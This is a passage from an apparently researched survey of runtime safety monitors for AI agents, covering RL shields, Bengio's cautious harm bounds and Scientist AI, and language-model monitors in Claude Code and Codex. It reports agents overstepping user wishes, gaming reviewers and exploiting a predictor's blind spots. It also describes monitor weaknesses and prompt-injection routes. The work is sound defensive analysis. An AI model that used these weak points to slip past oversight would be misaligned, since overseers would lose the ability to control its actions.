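The number of states grows very quickly with the number of things a model describes. A server with 40 settings that can each be on or off has about a trillion states, as many as the reduced Pac-Man maze. Jansen and colleagues needed about six hours on one processor to compute their largest shield, even though it looked only ten steps ahead.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compute the shield while the agent is running, and only for the decisions it is about to face. They tested this on a two-player version of Snake. A snake can turn only at crossings, so while it travels along a corridor, the program calculates the risk of each possible turn at the next one. In the slowest cases, looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second, 20 steps took about three seconds, and close to 30 steps took minutes. The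 time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

A calculation can take arbitrarily long, so the agent may reach a crossing before the answer is ready. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend the method only where the agent can safely wait. Factory robots that spend minutes on each task can often do so, unlike fast aircraft.

A shield doesn't need a written-out list of states if it has an exact simulator. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote 42 safety rules for 31 Atari games and found that the best available agents broke most of them. Their shield runs the game's emulator a limited number of steps ahead to check whether an action leads to a breach, and it made the agents safer overall. An emulator is an unusually good model because it is the same program that runs the game.

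Shields are rarely used in practice, even where they are suitable. Pranger and Könighofer attribute this to a lack of convenient software and to the expertise needed to write models. They offer a programming library that partly addresses the software problem, but it stores every state separately, so it can handle only small models.

### Removing the shield after training

An agent that trains under a shield makes fewer harmful mistakes while it learns. It may also learn less about avoiding them, which matters if the shield later fails or somebody switches it off.

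Alshiekh and colleagues recognised from the start that their shield could teach an agent to keep proposing unsafe actions. When the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the agent can receive the reward for the safe action as if its own proposal had earned it. Penalising unsafe proposals discourages them but doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will avoid them. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training, with or without the penalty.

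Carr and colleagues are more hopeful, reporting that agents trained under a shield stayed safe after the researchers gradually phased it out. They suggest that an agent can learn to imitate the shield. They mainly have in mind overly strict shields, where entering a forbidden state would be unfortunate but not dangerous.

The Snake experiments point the other way. Könighofer and colleagues trained four versions of an agent that won by cutting off its opponent, a tactic that involves frequent risks. Two of the versions received a penalty for every action the shield blocked, one under a strict shield and one under a lenient shield. Each version then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one:

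| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

The training method made little difference with the shield on, but the agent that had trained without one was clearly the best once the shield was off. The penalties helped, but not enough to close the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that an agent learns more easily from a collision than from a penalty for an action that might lead to one several moves later.

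Withdrawing the shield gradually may explain part of the disagreement, because the agent meets some danger while it is still learning. The Snake agents lost their shield all at once. The tasks also differed, and neither study shows how an agent would behave in a new one. For a monitor that must prevent serious harm, it is safer to rely on the Snake result. When the shield was switched off, the agent trained without one had 43 fewer wins, and the agent trained under an ordinary shield had 208 fewer. An agent that has always had a monitor may therefore propose more harmful actions than its record suggests, which would make any action that bypasses the monitor more dangerous. Its builders can check this by running it without the monitor in a simulator, where collisions do no damage.

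## Bounding harm when the model of the world is uncertain

A shield needs an accurate model, but a company's server records usually fit several theories of how the server works, and these can differ on whether an action is dangerous. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues showed how a monitor can set an upper limit on the probability of harm without knowing which theory is right. In their 2026 paper, they examine whether the neural network that makes such estimates could itself become dangerous. Both arguments are mathematically sound, but they rest on premises that are hard to check.

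### Four theories about one script

Suppose an agent proposes to run a new clean-up script on an online shop's server, and the harm event is that the shop loses orders. The monitor has four theories about the script, each weighted by the probability that it is right given the data so far. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to the theory's prior weight (its probability before any data) times the probability of the data under that theory.

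| Theory | Weight | Harm probability | Weight × harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script deletes only old files | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| It occasionally disrupts the backup | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| It often clashes with the accounts program | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| It deletes files that the order system needs | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

The last column adds up to about 0.038, which is the average harm probability. A monitor with a threshold of 0.05 would therefore allow the script. But if the script does delete files that the order system needs, the shop has a 90% chance of losing orders. The average stays low despite this danger because the theory that predicts it has so little weight.

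If the weights are right, harm would follow about 3.8% of the time over many decisions like this one, as the monitor estimated by averaging. But the weights depend partly on prior weights that somebody had to choose, and the shop may want a limit that holds for this particular script. Bengio and colleagues compare the monitor to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. The majority may outvote that member, so to be sure of not underestimating the danger, the committee has to act on its most pessimistic member's estimate.

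For almost any action, some far-fetched theory will predict disaster, so the monitor needs to ignore theories with too little weight. The cautious rule ranks the theories from highest weight to lowest and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. For the four theories, the shares of this combined weight are 1, 0.33, 0.082 and 0.02. The monitor uses the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps.

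| α | Theories kept | Cautious harm probability | Decision at a threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Top two | 0.01 | Allow |
| 0.05 | Top three | 0.2 | Veto |
| 0.01 | All four | 0.9 | Veto |

How cautious the rule is depends on the choice of α. With α at 0.1, the "cautious" value is lower than the average because the rule has dropped two theories that the average includes.

### Independent data

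The simplest guarantee applies to independent data, where every observation comes from the same unchanging process and none affects the others. If the true theory has nonzero prior weight and no two theories make identical predictions, the true theory's weight approaches 1 as data accumulate, so from some point on it outweighs every other theory.

After that point, the monitor doesn't need α. It can pick the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability, and use that theory's harm probability as its estimate. Let the chosen theory have weight w and harm probability p, and the true theory have weight w\* and harm probability p\*. The chosen theory has the highest product, so wp ≥ w\*p\*. The true theory has the highest weight, so w\*p ≥ wp. Together these give w\*p ≥ w\*p\*, so the monitor's estimate p is at least as high as the true harm probability p\*.

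The guarantee can't be used to tell when that point has arrived, and reaching it may take a long time. Suppose the script's true rate of losing orders is 1% of runs, but the monitor starts with odds of a thousand to one in favour of a 0.1% rate over the true one. Each run shifts the natural logarithm of the odds towards the true rate by about 0.014 on average, so it takes about 490 runs to bring the odds to even, and the shop will have lost orders in about five of them.

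### Dependent data

A monitor's data are rarely independent, because the agent chooses each action based on earlier results and each veto prevents the monitor from observing that action's outcome. The true theory may then never have more weight than its rivals, but its weight is unlikely to fall very far.

To see why, suppose a coin is fair, but the theory that it is fair has a prior weight of 0.1, and the theory that it lands heads 90% of the time has the other 0.9. After one head, the weight of the true theory falls to 0.058, and after one tail it rises to 0.357. The value of 1 divided by that weight starts at 10 and becomes either 17.2 or 2.8 with equal probability, so its average is still 10.

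Bengio and colleagues prove that the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight never rises on average. This holds for any set of theories and any dependence among the data. They compare the inverse to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. Such a share has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting price, because otherwise buyers could expect to profit by selling it at that point. So the true theory's weight has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior value.

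In general, let δ be the chance of failure that the company will accept. If

α < δ × prior weight of the true theory

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the monitor always keeps the true theory, and the true harm probability never exceeds the cautious value. The company accepts the risk δ once for the entire deployment, rather than again with each action.

This limit on how far the weight can fall is close to the best possible. Suppose the true theory again has a prior weight of 0.1 and gives the first observation a 5% chance, while its only rival gives that observation a 100% chance. If the two theories assign the same probabilities to all later observations, there is a 5% chance that the true theory's weight drops to about 0.0055 and stays there.

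The difficulty is that α may have to be extremely small. The table assumes that δ is 0.05 and that the leading theory has a weight of 0.5:

| Prior weight of the true theory | α must be below | Most theories the monitor could have to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | About 140 |
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | About 14,000 |
| One in a billion | 0.00000000005 | About 14 billion |

Even one in a billion may be optimistic. The 2026 paper suggests a prior that favours theories with short descriptions. If each extra bit halves the prior weight, a theory that takes 100 bits to write down has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of text, too few for any useful theory of a server. With α below 4 × 10⁻³², the monitor would probably always keep some theory that predicts disaster. The company doesn't know which theory is true, so it also has to guess the true theory's prior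 weight.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit problem, a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known subset of ten possible features, and a hidden setting determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's reward is the number of its features that count, plus random noise. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings corresponds to a theory, which is few enough for a computer to calculate every theory's weight exactly.

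If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The most rewarding arms are therefore also the most dangerous, which imitates a business whose profits conflict with safety. The agent favoured arms with high expected rewards and had up to 25 steps. An episode also ended if the monitor vetoed all ten arms. The researchers averaged the results over 10,000 episodes, for four monitors and several thresholds:

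| Monitor | Harm probability it used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All-knowing | The true one | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Averaging | The weighted average | No explosions at low thresholds, many at higher ones, and generally less reward than the all-knowing monitor |
| Cautious, for dependent data | The highest among the theories kept | With α near 0, few explosions and little reward; with α near 1, many explosions |
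| Cautious, for independent data | That of the theory with the highest product | About as restrictive as the other cautious monitor with a low α |

The all-knowing monitor made no errors, but it still allowed explosions at a threshold of 0.1 because risk accumulates over an episode. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of an explosion. Even a perfect limit on each action can therefore leave a high overall risk, as it did with some of the shields.

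With intermediate values of α, the cautious monitor for dependent data performed much like the averaging one, sometimes worse on both explosions and reward and sometimes better. Raising α generally increased both reward and explosions, but at a threshold of 0.1, explosions eventually ended so many episodes early that reward fell.

Each setting has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee here unless α is below about 0.001. In a separate test without vetoes, the cautious value was too high much more often than the theorem required. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a monitor with a large α usually underestimated the danger. Most of its overestimates were for safer actions. A veto monitor that errs this way blocks harmless actions and lets dangerous ones through.

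### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A computer can calculate the exact weights for a slot machine but not for a company's server. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024) reprints Bengio's blog post about the theorem with comments by one of his co-authors, who agrees with sceptics that obtaining the exact weights is the hard part. The usual substitute would be a neural network trained to estimate them, but then the monitor's builders have to consider whether the network might acquire goals of its own and understate the harm to pursue them.

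The 2026 paper addresses this with a design called Scientist AI, which Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is developing. Its central component is a predictor, a network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. The predictor's training data distinguish facts from claims. If an agent reports that a backup has finished, the data record only that the agent said so, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the backup finished. The predictor is meant to explain what people write instead of imitating it, so that it doesn't pick up human drives such as self-preservation.

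The second part of the design bans rewarding the predictor for the effects of its answers. If a network that forecasts bank runs were rewarded when its published forecasts came true, it could score well by publishing forecasts that cause runs. Scientist AI's training uses a fixed set of data, and nobody may adjust the predictor, or choose between versions of it, because of the effects of its answers. A company therefore may not deploy two versions of a monitor and keep the one with fewer accidents, though it may record the accidents as data for the next training run.

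Bengio and colleagues also state this ban mathematically. Roughly, training must treat two futures alike if they are equally probable beforehand and differ only in their labels. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the published predictions affect its direction. A predictor that treats left and right alike cannot steer the marker to +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 requires an equal pull towards −5. It can still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on the outcome having equally probable counterparts, and a harm such as a shop losing its orders may have none.

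A separate program uses the finished predictor as a guardrail. As in the server patch example, it compares the log-odds of harm if the agent acts with the log-odds if it abstains. The predictor's estimate is an average over theories, whereas the cautious rule acts on the worst plausible theory. The guardrail may still block the clean-up script. If the shop would otherwise have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing orders, running the script raises the log-odds by about 6, far above a margin of 0.7. But if other faults already gave the shop a 10% chance of losing orders, running the script would raise the log-odds by only about 0.3, and the guardrail would allow it.

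### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

In the 2026 argument, a predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm, over the whole deployment, by more than a limit set by the designers. Training is partly random, so the same procedure can produce many different predictors. The argument groups them into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal Bayesian ones. It then defines two numbers:

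- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks start out with random settings.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that share in any band.

The theorem is

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

For example, if at most one in a billion predictors in any band is dangerous, and training multiplies this share by at most a thousand, the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

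In each band, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C_bad times the share before, and the share before is at most R_shell, so the share after is at most C_bad times R_shell. Since this limit holds in every band, it holds for all the predictors together. Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once one grants the premise that training doesn't greatly increase the dangerous share. The ban on rewarding consequences is a reason to believe that premise, though the proof doesn't use it. Without such rewards, nothing in training directly favours dangerous predictors.

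The case for a tiny R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose a chatbot can harm its users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each of 100 people. If 1% of predictors would make each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

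But the number is tiny only because the calculation assumes that errors are independent. If 1% of predictors fail to recognise emotional dependence as a harm, that one failure may cause each of them to make all 10,000 errors, and 1% of predictors would then be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a broad error would usually increase the training loss, moving the predictor into a different band, and would conflict with related statements in the data. They also admit that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the relevant errors barely affect the training loss. The argument therefore depends on how often one underlying mistake can cause many errors without noticeably increasing the loss.

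Nobody can calculate either number directly. The paper proposes searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

The argument also depends on the guardrail working with an ideal predictor, which a limit on each output doesn't ensure. If a hundred outputs each raised the log-odds by 0.1 and the increases added up, a one-in-a-million risk would become about 2%. Designers would therefore have to divide an overall risk budget among the outputs, or otherwise show that the total risk stays acceptable.

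### What the argument excludes

The argument covers only the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, manipulation of the prior or the training data, hostile queries, groups of interacting predictors, and the safety of agents built on the predictor.

For a veto monitor, the most important exclusion from the theorem is honest mistakes. If no record mentions that the accounts program uses a certain file, an honest predictor may well approve a script that deletes that file. The predictor would still be safe by the theorem's standard, which measures danger against the ideal estimate from the available data, because that estimate would be wrong too. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is plausible for hidden goals, but a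 predictor can match the ideal estimate and still miss a danger that the data don't reveal.

### When the true theory is missing

Both of the 2024 guarantees fail if the monitor's set of theories doesn't include the true one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the monitor considers only the theories that it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. Whenever heads are ahead by 12, the monitor favours the first theory by about 130 to 1, and whenever tails are ahead by 12, it favours the second by the same odds. Over a long series of tosses, both will happen many times, so the monitor will repeatedly become confident in a false theory.

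*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the 2024 paper, argues that the condition is circular. Confirming that the set contains the truth would require verifying that the monitor's model of the world is adequate for predicting harm, which the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. It accepts the proofs and regards establishing the condition as work still to be done.

The 2026 paper addresses this by allowing theories of any length, written in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code, so the set could include any known scientific model. The true theory is then much more likely to be in the set, but its prior weight is very small, which requires a lower α and makes the cautious rule veto more. The circularity is less serious for simple machines. Engineers may be able to list every way a water tank's valves can fail, so the 2024 bound could be useful there without a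 general theory of the world.

### Vetoes that prevent learning

Some theories fit all the past data and still predict harm from a harmless action. Such a theory loses weight only when someone takes the action and no harm follows. If the monitor vetoes the action every time, this never happens, so the veto can become permanent.

Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate safe actions. For the clean-up script, with α at 0.01, a single harmless run by a member of staff would reduce the cautious value from 0.9 to 0.2, because the calculation would no longer include the theory about the order files. After ten harmless runs, the value would be 0.01. But someone has to accept the risk of the first run, and a mentor can't demonstrate every action that a capable agent might invent.

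### Approximate answers and hidden information

For a realistic system, there are too many theories to list or weigh exactly, and finding the worst plausible one before each action is even harder. Bengio and colleagues propose training networks to estimate the answers quickly, and cite research on smaller problems as evidence that this is feasible. In his blog post, Bengio adds that more computing power can bring these estimates closer to the exact answers, so this kind of safety could improve as AI advances.

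The 2026 paper assumes that the predictor's answers approach the ideal ones for nearly all questions that arise in use. The predictor may still give confident wrong answers to rare questions, and an untrusted agent can search for actions that lead to those questions. The 2024 paper raised the problem of how to stop an agent from learning to exploit such loopholes. The proposed remedy is to use wider safety margins and to abstain when the estimate is too uncertain. This helps only if the predictor's uncertainty is accurate, and it leads to more vetoes.

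Another objection is that a network may contain information about a danger that never affects its answers. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". In Scientist AI, a component called the Explainer proposes possible reasons in plain language, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. These estimates contribute to the final answer, and training penalises inconsistencies between them, so a made-up justification should increase the training loss. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem, because some information in the network may be impossible to put into words. They argue that hidden information could cause serious harm only through many coordinated errors, so the reply again depends on R_shell being small.

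### Progress towards a working system

The slot machine experiment is the only test of a guardrail in either paper. The 2026 paper proposes experiments to test its assumptions but reports none. In April 2026, Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the next year or two would require a lot of engineering and more computing power. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, while a model on the scale of the leading ones would cost billions. Critics doubt that the approach will be as sound in practice as in theory, and think it may arrive too late to matter. Bengio answers that a predictor could improve the guardrails around existing agents fairly early, before anyone builds a full-scale system.

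Adapting an existing language model would be a cheaper first step. According to the 2026 paper, this could provide evidence about the method's benefits, but the paper's safety argument assumes a predictor trained from scratch. An adapted model would already have learned to imitate people, and probably to seek their approval.

In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini.

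## Using a language model to monitor a software agent

A company that runs a coding agent can ask a language model whether each proposed command is dangerous. Companies today usually have neither the list of server states needed to compute a shield nor the weighted set of theories needed to compute a cautious harm probability. The designers have to decide what information to give the model, whether to ask for a verdict or a forecast, and how to turn the answer into a veto. Published tests show that these choices can change the error rates considerably.

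### What the monitor sees

Suppose a manager asks an online shop's agent to "clean up the old discount codes", and the agent proposes a command that deletes 400 codes. The command alone shows that the deletion is large, but not whether anybody asked for it. The manager's request helps to settle that. The agent's history would show whether it had checked that the codes had expired, and its reasoning might explain why it chose these 400.

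More information can make the monitor worse, because the agent writes some of it. The monitor in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and tool results. An explanation can be a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved a deletion earlier. Tool results can contain instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. When Anthropic included both, the monitor did worse on a set of real actions in which the agent had overstepped. When the monitor received only the commands, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but vetoed things that users had plainly requested.

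If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, a monitor that doesn't see tool results can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it. Anthropic has since restored some context in a safer form, and the monitor doesn't have to rely on the agent for it. As Anthropic explained in August 2026, the monitor now receives the current state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private.

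When an agent delegates part of a task to a helper agent, its instruction replaces the user's request in the helper's session, so everything the helper does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore compares the instruction with the user's request when the agent delegates, while that request is still available, and reviews the helper's actions after the helper finishes.

A monitor that can't see the agent's reasoning will also miss a harmful plan whose individual steps look innocent. Anthropic treats monitoring the reasoning as a separate, complementary check.

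### Rules written in advance

If people can say beforehand which actions are unacceptable, the monitor needs little judgement at runtime. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing rules about such actions. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, if the recipient is not a verified family member, the agent must ask the user. Other responses are to stop, to take a prepared action or to have the agent's own model reconsider. Checking the conditions takes about 3 milliseconds, while an average run of the coding agent takes 25 seconds.

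Wang and colleagues tested the rules on 750 requests for risky code in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. In two categories the agent hadn't written the risky code. Excluding those categories, the share is 91%, in line with the "over 90%" they report. They inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks used in the test, so the rules would be more likely to miss a danger that nobody had described.

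Writing rules takes work, but a language model can write some of them from examples. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, then among the best models, caught 87% of risky programs that o1 had not seen, but missed about 29% of hazardous tasks for a household robot. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one meant to prevent dangerous pouring that banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

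*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) starts from existing documents, such as company handbooks and government regulations. A language model extracts each policy and translates it into a logical rule about statements that are either true or false. It then splits up vague rules and merges duplicates. At runtime, the monitor looks up the rules for the proposed action, uses tools to determine which statements are true, and runs code to check each rule.

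Some extracted rules are wrong or trivial, and enforcing all of them strictly would cause many false vetoes. Each rule therefore has a weight learned from labelled examples, and the monitor compares taking the action with not taking it. If the action breaks rules with a total weight of w that would otherwise hold, the comparison comes to

score = (1 − eʷ) / (1 + eʷ)

The monitor vetoes the action if the score is below a limit set by the user. Suppose the limit is −0.2. Breaking a rule with a weight of 0.2 gives a score of −0.10, and breaking one with a weight of 0.3 gives −0.15, so the monitor allows either. Breaking both gives −0.24, so the monitor vetoes the action.

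Chen and colleagues tested the monitor on recorded runs of a web agent, including runs in which they had attacked the agent through its memory or through the pages it visited. The figures are averages over the two kinds of attack:

| Method | Accuracy | False veto rate | Broken rules identified | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy in one prompt | 75% | 7% | 32% | 6.5 s |
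| GPT-4o checking every rule in turn | 82% | 17% | 72% | 78 s |
| ShieldAgent | 91% | 5% | 90% | 32 s |

Checking the rules one by one more than doubled the false veto rate, because one mistaken finding was enough for a veto. If half the runs were unsafe, ShieldAgent's 91% accuracy and 5% false veto rate would imply that it missed about 13% of the unsafe runs. In a live test on the software site GitLab, feedback from the monitor raised the share of completed tasks that complied with policy from 23% to 51%.

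### Forecasting what will happen

Rules usually describe the present situation, but some dangers develop over several steps. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), earlier called Pro2Guard, estimates future danger from records of the agent's past behaviour. It uses a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to every other state. These probabilities already include the agent's usual choices, so the chain has no separate actions, unlike the Markov decision processes used in shields.

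A household robot, for example, must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Designers describe each state by a few facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. They run the robot repeatedly and count which state follows each one. In 31 of 184 steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, the robot turned the stove on, so that move has a probability of about 17%. A program uses all these counts to calculate the chance of ever reaching the dangerous state.

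Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested several thresholds on household tasks, either stopping the agent or warning it and letting it choose again:

| Response | Harm probability that triggers it | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.1 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.1 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

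At the strictest threshold, stopping the agent prevented nearly all the harm but also most of the work. Warning it instead preserved much more of the work but allowed over five times as many unsafe outcomes.

In simulated driving, a threshold of 0.7 caused no false alarms on safe runs, and the monitor gave some warning before every violation. But the warning came less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios, and only a hundredth of a second ahead in one, too late for any fallback. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 gave earlier warnings in some scenarios but raised the false alarm rate to 75%, and at 0.3 the rate was 100%.

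Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 recorded runs. By their own analysis, an estimate accurate to within 0.1 would need at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for the household tasks. An error of 0.1 is as large as the strictest threshold in the table. More runs would not help if the designers had left an important fact out of the state. A new version of the agent would also need new counts.

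Nobody can list the relevant facts for every office task, so another approach is to have a language model forecast in words. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, trained a guard called Vanguard that first writes a short, neutral account of what the agent will probably do next, then labels the situation safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. In one example, an agent has set up lighting software that depends on a particular graphics driver, and later proposes to update the driver for a different task. The update looks routine, but it would break the earlier setup.

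The training data came from simulated runs split at 75,180 decision points, and GPT-5.5 wrote the labels. Training rewarded each forecast both for resembling what happened next and for helping the second step reach the right label. In one benchmark, the agent completed 68% of ordinary tasks when training combined the two rewards, but fewer than 40% when it used either alone.

Averaged over four benchmarks, attacks and other unsafe outcomes occurred in 39.7% of test cases without a guard, 23.0% with six other defences and 7.1% with Vanguard. On three of the benchmarks, the rate was 7.2% with Vanguard and 14.9% with a version trained without forecasting. The rate was 5.2% when Vanguard was given a summary of what actually happened next, so its own forecasts were almost as useful as that summary. Forecasting did better here than in the work of Zhao and colleagues, who used models that had not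 been trained to forecast.

Xiong and colleagues used only 97 tasks, all from one benchmark, to test how much Vanguard interferes with ordinary work. The agent completed 68% of them with or without Vanguard, which is encouraging but provides little evidence of how often the guard would interrupt other kinds of work. They also trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

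### A fast filter before a slower judge

In Claude Code, Anthropic reserves careful reasoning for actions that a fast filter has flagged, because reasoning carefully about every action would be slow and take a lot of compute. The filter answers only yes or no. The slower review uses the same model as the filter and almost the same text, so it can reuse most of the filter's computation.

Based on the overall error rates given earlier, the review cleared about 95% of the filter's false alarms but also released about 11% of the dangerous actions the filter had caught. Such a review can't lower the miss rate, because it examines only the actions the filter has blocked. For irreversible harm, a company might prefer to let the filter's veto stand and accept more interruptions. Anthropic designed its monitor never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, even at the user's request.

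In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions, but every fix it found made the monitor worse overall.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. When Codex needs to go beyond those limits, a separate reviewer agent decides whether it may. The reviewer does not check actions inside the sandbox, just as file edits go unchecked in Claude Code, but the sandbox limits the damage those actions can do. OpenAI stops the run after repeated denials, partly to discourage the agent from gaming the reviewer.

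### Error rates in real use

Most published error rates concern Claude Code, and they vary enormously with the test:

| Test of Claude Code's monitor | Cases | Miss rate | False veto rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| Real actions that overstepped the user's wishes | 52 | 17% | – |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
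| Clearly dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | – |
| Outside test with ambiguous requests | 253 | 81% | 19.8% |

The false veto rate of 0.4% is per action. If errors were independent, a session with 100 such actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false veto. Anthropic can tolerate this because the agent usually finds another way to proceed.

The last row comes from the independent stress test in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 51 of the 142 harmful actions never reached the monitor, mostly because they were file edits. The monitor examined the other 91 and let 64 of them through, a miss rate of 70%. The edits therefore explain less than half of the 115 misses. The test concentrated on requests that left the agent's authority unclear, and Anthropic found most of its own monitor's errors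 on such requests too. A language model, checked by people, decided which actions exceeded that authority, and stricter or looser judges would have produced different rates.

Giving the monitor more context seems to help. The safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more information about its surroundings. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improved monitor also caught about half of the attacks that Apollo had kept secret and the earlier version had missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to examples Anthropic had seen.

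Anthropic commissioned another test of Claude Code's monitor from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted instructions succeeded with the monitor on, but only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so the test is weak evidence of the monitor's effect. The Codex results are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.8% of the time with the reviewer in place, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

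Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. Users chose their own settings, so part of the gap may come from differences in their work.

OpenAI's own evaluation compares the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved. To measure safety, it relies partly on artificial cases, because the company's internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Any developer whose agent mostly behaves well has this problem, which explains why Anthropic's set of real overstepping cases contains only 52.

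### Checking at three stages

All these monitors check an action once, just before it happens. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can be enough, however good its model, because some of the necessary information doesn't exist when the check runs.

Their example is a care robot that has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if a resident needs it, and not disturb anyone's rest. Before the robot sets off, a first check can compare its plan with the request and the home's policies. This check can reject a plan that leaves out the water, but it can't detect that staff have just closed Room 15 for a medical procedure. A second check, using current sensor data, can block that visit. Neither check can predict that a resident will step into the corridor, so a third has to monitor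 the robot's movements and stop it in time.

The same division works for the shop's discount codes. The first check can test whether the manager wanted any codes deleted. Just before the command runs, the second can check whether customers are using any of the 400 codes. The third can count deletions as they happen and stop the command at the 401st.

If each of the three checks succeeds 99% of the time, the system is safe at least 97% of the time, even if their failures never overlap. A more exact figure comes from multiplying three probabilities: that the first check succeeds, that the second succeeds when the first has, and that the third succeeds when both have. A strong check can't make up for a weak one, so if the first fails 10% of the time, the system can't be safe more than 90% of the time.

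Bensalem and colleagues respond to four alternative views. They argue that training safety into the agent or learning it from data is unlikely to replace separately certified checks, though learning is useful for perception. They agree that absolute guarantees are preferable to probabilities where possible, but point out that language models behave unpredictably and sensors are imperfect. They concede that three checks in a row may be too slow for fast control, and limit their proposal to agents that have time to plan. They also concede that a system could pass every check by blocking everything. In response, they cite another system, VeriGuard, which stopped nearly all attacks without greatly reducing the agent's usefulness, but they have no theory of the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

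The argument about timing is convincing, but it doesn't show that three separate monitors are necessary. A single monitor could run before the task, before each command and during execution, with new information each time. Bensalem and colleagues would count this as three stages in one component. That makes their claim less demanding and therefore harder to refute. Their stronger point is that separate stages let engineers measure each stage's failure rate and find the weak one. Nobody yet has a good method for doing this with language models, because each step of a run depends on earlier ones and every new model requires fresh measurements.

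### Probabilities and labels

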